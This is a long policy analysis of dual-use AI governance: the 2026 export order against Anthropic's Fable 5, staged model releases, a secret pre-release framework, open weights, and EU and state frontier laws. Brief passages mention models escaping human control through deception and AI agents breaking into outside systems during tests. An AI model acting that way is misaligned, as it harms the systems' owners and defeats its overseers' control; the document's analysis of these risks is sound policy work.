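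The Commerce Department could fairly argue that blocking a list of countries wouldn't keep out a Russian intelligence officer, who can open an account with an online service from anywhere. But accepting that argument would turn a rule about specific risky exports into a ban on serving foreigners generally, including a French accountant. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis, but it finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

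The other ground is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department place *interim controls* on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the Act's process for consulting other agencies and notifying the public before it identified the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

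Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review. He said "is informed" letters don't need one, unlike licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments help to review. That may be a good answer for the first ground, because § 744.22 allows BIS to notify a company directly. It doesn't obviously answer the members' question about the second ground, because they asked about a requirement in the Act itself.

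Both grounds also assume that Anthropic was exporting something. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States or, within the country, releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person. The second kind, a *deemed export*, counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing a controlled drawing to the French accountant in Ohio would count as exporting it to France. It is much less clear what Anthropic exports when the accountant asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet.

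### Weights, answers or access

Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The export could be the model's weights, particular answers that the model gives, or any use of the running model.

Export law fits a model's weights best, because anyone who has them has the whole model. Sending them to a server in Paris would be an export in the usual sense. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix a jailbreak.

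Even for employees, the result depends on how the law classifies weights. The rule on deemed exports covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code, the form a computer runs. Harvard Law Review says that giving someone access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. If courts instead decided that weights are more like object code, showing them to a foreign engineer in California wouldn't be a deemed export.

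A control on answers would be narrower. The 2018 Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled weapon part might qualify, and the user would clearly have received it. Help with checking a spreadsheet wouldn't qualify. This argument could support a duty to block certain kinds of answer, but it gives little support to the June order, which named two whole models and didn't say which controlled items their answers might help someone make. It would also cover answers the model hasn't written yet, but BIS has said that *potential* access to technology isn't a release.

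The order restricted access itself, and the main obstacle to treating access as an export is the government's own past statements. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website when the order came out. Under current BIS regulations, a "release" requires an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of it, and a person who chats with Fable 5 doesn't see its weights or design.

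The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a Chinese company can copy much of what Fable 5 does this way, giving it access starts to look like slowly handing over the model. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this argument, since it has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of distillation.

Harvard Law Review answers with the example of object code. The rules don't treat showing it to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to recover the source code. The comparison is useful but doesn't settle the question, because distillation seems to be a more practical way to copy a model's abilities than reverse engineering has traditionally been for software. A better objection is that distillation takes an enormous number of questions. This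 could justify limits on how much one customer may ask, or checks on suspicious groups of accounts, without restricting ordinary uses such as an accountant asking about a spreadsheet.

Anthropic might also have claimed an exception for software that its maker has already distributed widely. Harvard Law Review calls this argument plausible, but it would require Anthropic to argue that letting people use Fable 5 amounts to distributing it, which is close to what the government needs to prove. If giving people access doesn't count as distribution, the exception doesn't apply, but then it is hard to say what Anthropic exported.

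### A bill that would fill the gap

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department clearer authority. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, five months before the order. It would let the department regulate a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the commerce secretary decides the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The definition depends on the user's nationality and doesn't require the user to be abroad, so it could cover the accountant in Ohio. The department would have to keep two congressional committees informed but wouldn't need their approval.

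Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version of the bill in December 2025, saying that the 2018 Act "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the House bill as awaiting action in the Senate's banking committee. Critics of the June order take the bill as a sign that the department lacks this power. The bill is good evidence that many members of Congress believed this, but legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. Passing the bill wouldn't fully settle the question either, because it applies only to items that export control law already covers, and whether an AI model is such an item is still disputed.

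BIS didn't have to decide whether renting chips is itself an export when it wrote its November rule, because the rule, as Morrison Foerster explain, controls the hardware that goes to the data centre. BIS can't easily do the same for a model like Fable 5, because a company that serves foreign customers from American data centres doesn't ship anything. The November rule also deleted the control on model weights, so the theory that fits the law best no longer has an entry on the control list to support it.

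Sanctions law might be better suited than export law to controlling access to AI models. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, under a statute that lets the president restrict a broad range of transactions with foreigners in an emergency. But that statute exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and a model's answers may qualify for the exemption.

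### How the order ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Citing a letter seen by Reuters, DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them.

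Lutnick said publicly that BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Diversion* normally means that goods sold to one customer end up with another. The new classifier changes what Fable 5 will do for any user, American or foreign, but it doesn't stop a foreign intelligence officer from opening an account. An American criminal could also have used the original jailbreak just as easily as a foreign one. The government used a law about who receives an item to get a company to make its product safer.

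In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick also reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios adds that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had built its legal technology platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). One of its lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as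 quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on any of the three theories.

### Recalling a product already in use

An exporter normally applies for a licence before the goods leave. Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days when the order came, and people had started to depend on it, some of them to defend computer systems from attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Axios reports that losing access weakened the cyber defences of allied countries. Officials might reasonably accept this harm to stop a serious attack, so it doesn't show that the order was wrong. But it is much greater than the harm from delaying a shipment of centrifuges, which nobody is using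 yet.

The order did show that a government can stop people from using a model very quickly if the developer keeps the weights. A developer that had published its weights online could not cut off access. This gives developers an incentive to publish their weights, which is awkward because those that keep them can monitor their users and repair their safeguards.

Companies also had no way to know in advance what would trigger such an order, whereas a chip exporter can multiply two numbers to see whether a chip needs a licence. Reuters quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it and had received approval. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make one that resists every jailbreak.

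Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, using a temporary category already on the control list. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a way to grade jailbreaks. Under the current proposal, they would grade a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. These are sensible criteria, but the companies would be grading their own products, and by Anthropic's tests the jailbreak that led to the order would add very little to what existing tools can do.

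Officials don't seem eager to replace private letters with published rules. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained in July that the government increasingly makes major policy through letters to individual companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on releasing frontier models but didn't think more regulation necessarily meant more national security. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The legal basis for those tools is still untested, and a company that receives another letter like Anthropic's would have to comply at once or risk prosecution while it disputed that basis.

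## How have these ideas shaped decisions to release or withhold models?

During the dispute over the bird-flu papers, officials found no workable way to give the dangerous details only to the scientists who needed them. AI developers have an easier task because they can let someone use a model without giving them a copy, as Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018. This gives developers options between secrecy and publication, which differ most importantly in how much the developer can undo afterwards.

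### From secrecy to open weights

Irene Solaiman, who worked on the release of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, distinguishes six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Most recent decisions fit into four:

| Who can use the model | What the developer can still take back |
|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Everything, unless somebody steals or leaks the weights |
| Vetted outsiders | Any user's access, and the developer knows who each user is |
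| Anyone with an account | Access, though a banned user may open another account |
| Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing that people have already copied |

A developer can't take back the answers a model has already given, whatever the level of access. A user who has learned from a model about a flaw in a bank's software will still know about it after the developer closes their account.

A developer that keeps the weights can also watch how people use the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers that check each answer as the model writes it. If something looks dangerous, the system can pause while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold the answer. Staff and software may then review the whole account. Account review helps with the dual-use problem because an attacker and a defender may ask the same question, but their questions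 over a month will probably differ. The developer can do none of this when people run the model on their own computers.

### GPT-2, released in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, but declined to publish the full version. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Its announcement mentioned biotechnology and cybersecurity, where researchers had long argued about whether to publish work that others could misuse. OpenAI released four versions of the model that year, from smallest to largest: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

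OpenAI and outside researchers used the intervals to study the risks. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the 355-million-weight model's writing at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. The last doubling in size therefore made little difference to credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it thought was too low to rely on alone. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

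OpenAI had already lost control of the timing by then. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

It is hard to say whether delaying GPT-2's release prevented any misuse, because the lack of misuse could mean either that the caution worked or that the model was never dangerous. The second explanation seems more likely, since its text often drifted off topic. Releasing weights in stages is also only partly cautious, because OpenAI could have stopped after any stage but couldn't have withdrawn the sizes it had already published.

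### Mythos Preview and the patching problem

Seven years later, Anthropic had much better evidence of danger. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would not make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

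Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good.

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. In a progress report of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and which volunteers often maintain. The numbers fall quickly between discovery and repair:

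| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that only the model had rated as serious, because a few maintainers asked to see reports straight away.)

Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. The figure is low partly because many reports were recent, and Anthropic follows a convention that gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Anthropic may also have missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked the company to slow down. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code. Patching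 is a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, so finding flaws faster does little to speed up the whole process.

These results come from the company that sells the model, but outside evidence supports them. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model.

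On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) it predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said it had no safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had them. A week later it released Fable 5, a model with comparable hacking skills, to the public with new safeguards. Either Anthropic had finished those safeguards very quickly or it had lowered its estimate of how strong they needed to be. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department forced the model off the market.

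OpenAI vetted its users more loosely. Neowin reports that OpenAI opened its security-focused models to thousands of developers while Anthropic was restricting Mythos to a small group. Broader access lets more defenders use the models, but a larger group is also more likely to include someone who lied on their application.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

Anthropic chose to limit the release of Mythos Preview, while OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a launch. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

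OpenAI's tests give some support to both sides of that judgement. On one benchmark of exploiting software flaws, Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some parts of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks.

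On 26 June about 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company said this kind of approval process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders.

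The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6 further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers got it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

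### A voluntary framework

The official was referring to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies had 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".
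3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

In the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, although many summaries describe them as a period before *public* release. The earlier draft allowed 90 days, TechTarget reports. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The test for which models are covered considers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens wouldn't be covered.

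The order explicitly says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the order couldn't lawfully have authorised this, because the president would have needed either an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

Officials finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry don't know which models it covers, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. There is a good case for keeping the hacking test secret, since developers could otherwise train models to look weak on it, but that doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

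### Is it a licence?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a "de facto" licensing system. He made the case at length in August in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and used the term again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. He points to the sequence of events. The government announced a voluntary scheme, and ten days later used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to a request it disliked. Conner says that no single step amounts to licensing, but that companies now know what may happen if they refuse.

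People with quite different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, and its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an approval system that is called voluntary but isn't.

The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies but less so about OpenAI's motives. Axios' source said that OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic, so it might have accepted some limits anyway. OpenAI also wanted a good relationship with the people designing the permanent system.

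When the government informally asks a developer to delay a release, the developer is in one respect worse off than under a real licensing system, because it has no refusal to challenge. A company that wants to build a reactor knows what it must submit and can challenge a refusal in court. Even the old licensing scheme for encryption, which was vague and slow, produced decisions.

Conner worries that a president could use this power to favour friends. For example, the government could secretly name one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other party's. He offers no evidence that this has happened. He would still let the government restrict a dangerous model temporarily, under a law that required public disclosure and allowed companies to go to court.

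Others think the order is too weak. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praises the idea of a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which any compulsory system would need, but criticizes the order for going no further. The two criticisms are compatible, because a government can have too little formal power to review models and too much informal power over the companies that make them.

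### The dispute over open weights

The framework excludes open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security. The exclusion seems backwards if the aim is to catch mistakes before they become permanent, because open weights are the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. It makes more sense practically, since most of the best open models are Chinese and their developers are unlikely to send them to the NSA for a month.

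Legal problems may also discourage regulation. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of a model once they publish it.

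The usual way to judge an open release is by its *marginal risk*. The US telecommunications agency, the NTIA, used this test in its July 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which asked how much risk open weights add beyond the risk from closed models and other existing technology. Suppose that 10 attackers a year succeed with ordinary tools, 12 would succeed if they could also use a closed model, and 15 would succeed if they could download the model's weights. The marginal risk of publishing the weights is the difference between 15 and 12, or three more successful attackers a year. The NTIA also weighed marginal benefits. It found too little evidence to justify restricting the open models of the time, and recommended that the government keep monitoring them and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

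This test is sensible because it stops people from blaming open models for things that a search engine already makes possible. But it can miss risk that accumulates when developers apply it to one release after another. If each new open model increases the number of successful attacks by 10%, no single release looks alarming, yet after eight releases the number has more than doubled (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1). Each developer can also truthfully say that somebody else's model is nearly as good. The greatest marginal risk comes from the first open model to reach a dangerous level, and developers may not recognise that level until later.

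Limiting access to a closed model gives defenders a head start of months rather than years, because the best open models don't trail the best closed ones by much. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and in November 2026 Ahmed thought Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If those figures apply to hacking, an open model as good as Mythos Preview should appear between about July 2026 and January 2027. General measures of ability may not track hacking closely, but Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months from June overlaps with that range.

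Western companies publish weights too. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its Large 4 model in October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

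Anyone can download a large open model, but most home computers don't have enough memory to run it. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs about 15 of them. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces this to four chips but usually lowers quality somewhat. The full version of GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes and fits on a cheap laptop. A large open model is therefore harder for a lone criminal to use than GPT-2 was, though they could rent the chips by the hour.

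Supporters of open models also have an economic argument. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patients' records to another company, and a small firm can adapt one to its trade. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it within hours in June, but a business that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it. Open models appeal to people who want AI to spread partly because nobody else can switch off a downloaded copy, which is also why they worry security officials.

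### What a delay costs

People who object to limits on release often say the limits will hold back the economy. RANE (2026), a company that advises businesses on risk, warned in June that the restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that businesses that use AI but don't develop it now depend on a review they have no part in.

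The cost of a short delay looks fairly small. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days, so a 30-day wait leaves users with models whose horizon is shorter by a factor of

2^(30/110) ≈ 1.2.

If every release waits 30 days, users stay 30 days behind and don't fall further back. A company that takes 18 months to put a new tool into use would hardly notice the delay, but it would affect a programmer who switches models on the day they come out, or an American developer whose Chinese competitor releases a similar model during the wait.

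The longer a model is limited to selected partners, the more of its benefits are lost, including some benefits to security. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced defensive tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, at best roughly one in a thousand of those who will probably need such tools. A small-town water company is less likely than Microsoft to have access, and it may need the help more. Since October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for three levels of access to its strongest models, which should widen the group considerably.

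A head start also helps only if defenders can finish their work in time. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then had to install the patch. The executive order gives thirty days to the government, not to the maintainers, and that is a third of the time the software industry normally allows before publishing a flaw. Paying more people to check and patch open-source software might therefore protect people as much as another month of restricted access, without delaying anyone else's use of the model.

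## How have these ideas shaped domestic AI law?

In 2023 the first major American rules for frontier models used "dual-use" in their central definition. Later laws use the terms "systemic risk" or "frontier" instead, but they cover much the same dangers. They differ more in whom they bind and in the consequences for companies that don't comply.

### The dual-use foundation model

The definition appears in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October. A *dual-use foundation model* had to meet five conditions:

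- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- The training was mostly *self-supervised*, meaning that the data supplied the right answers, as when a model predicts the next word of a text.
- It had at least tens of billions of weights.
- It was useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

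Only the last condition concerns danger, and the others roughly describe a large general-purpose model. NTIA pointed out that AI researchers don't require a "foundation model" to have a minimum number of weights, and that not every foundation model has dual-use abilities.

The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. The third example stretches the meaning of "dual-use", because a model that deceives its developer can do harm without anybody misusing it. A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards, which fits the view that the potential for misuse lies in the weights.

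The order used training compute as a stand-in for these abilities until officials could write something better. Developers had to report any model above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. They had to tell the government about planned training, the results of safety tests, who held the weights and how they protected them. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were. The limit for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it would reach the threshold for a model in

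10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × weights × tokens, shows what size of model the threshold would catch. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the estimate counts only these *active* weights. A model with one trillion of them reaches 10²⁶ operations after

10²⁶ / (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³, or 17 trillion tokens.

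| Active weights | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 167 trillion |
| 300 billion | 5.6 trillion | 56 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion |

Outside researchers put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the order was aimed at the next generation.

The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Anyone who wilfully withholds information required under the act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Developers didn't need permission to train or release anything, so the scheme resembled the declarations of nuclear material that countries make to the IAEA more than it did a reactor licence, although no inspectors checked the developers' reports.

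In July 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute published draft voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It advised developers to work out how people might misuse a model before building it, protect its weights from theft, and delay release until the risks were under control. The institute issued a second draft in January 2025, days before President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

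The idea of treating powerful AI as dual-use outlasted Biden's order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that Trump's order of June 2026 gives agencies some similar tasks and treats "covered frontier models" as potential dual-use tools. Developers could calculate from the text of Biden's order whether it applied, but the thresholds in the newer framework are secret.

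### Systemic risk in the European Union

The term "systemic risk" comes from banking, where one bank's failure can bring down others. The EU's AI Act uses it for dangers that could spread widely from the most capable general-purpose models. Under the Act, these dangers can come from a model's reach as well as its abilities. The European Commission may consider, among other things, whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Wide adoption can therefore count toward classifying a model as a systemic risk, whereas the American definitions depend only on what a model can do and how much computing went into it.

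The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

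This is closest to product safety law. A company can put its model on the market without prior approval, but the regulator can later order a recall. The Act also excludes systems built only for military use, so it covers dual-use only in the wide sense.

As a product safety law, the EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into outside systems during tests. Some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

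### Frontier developers in three states

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how risky their uses were. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53.

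*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. Companies also know far more about their models than officials do. The law therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to publish the evidence, and gives the government ways to check it.

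SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
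- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition came two years after Biden's order and covers nearly the same dangers, but it doesn't use the word "dual-use".

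"Trust but verify" is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan often repeated during nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. The treaty he signed in 1987 let each side inspect the other's missile bases. SB 53 gives California no comparable right to enter an AI company and examine a model, so officials depend on companies' reports, whistleblowers and the threat of a lawsuit. Despite the slogan, the law is closer to product safety regulation than to arms control. It also borrows from the safety cases that nuclear operators write, but companies can release a model without a regulator first accepting their safety argument. Singer and colleagues think California will need to build its capacity to evaluate models and companies' claims about them.

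New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same revenue limit. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and is broadly similar, but from 2028 it will also require large developers to have annual independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in an American state. Of the three state laws, SB 315 comes closest to the outside inspections that reactor operators face, although its auditors can't close anything down.

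The American fines are much smaller than the European ones. A company with sales of $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in November 2026, would cover a $1 million American fine with about ten minutes of sales. A European fine of 3% would cost it $1.5 billion. A state fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a major release, though a company could commit several violations, and bad publicity may matter more than the money.

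### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This gave lawmakers a reason to doubt the 10²⁶ figure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributes this to rapid progress in training methods. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic confirmed that its count includes reinforcement learning, so the low totals don't come from leaving out the later stages of training.

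The word "most" matters because one reply to the post, by Vladimir Nesov, argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more training compute than the threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and still needs a published plan. But its models below the threshold aren't legally frontier models, so the law doesn't require a report when it releases one, however capable the model is. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway. The law wouldn't apply at all to a less careful company that kept every model below the threshold.

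The problem gets worse with time. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year. If that rate had held since Biden's order, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have taken, three years later,

10²⁶ / 6³ ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations.

That is about a twentieth of even the European threshold. The estimate is rough, and the compute needed for some abilities may fall more slowly than for others, but the threshold would still become outdated if progress were half as fast.

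In October 2026 David Sacks, the former White House adviser, attacked a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because it would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his fear that the bill would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. On 30 November he put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

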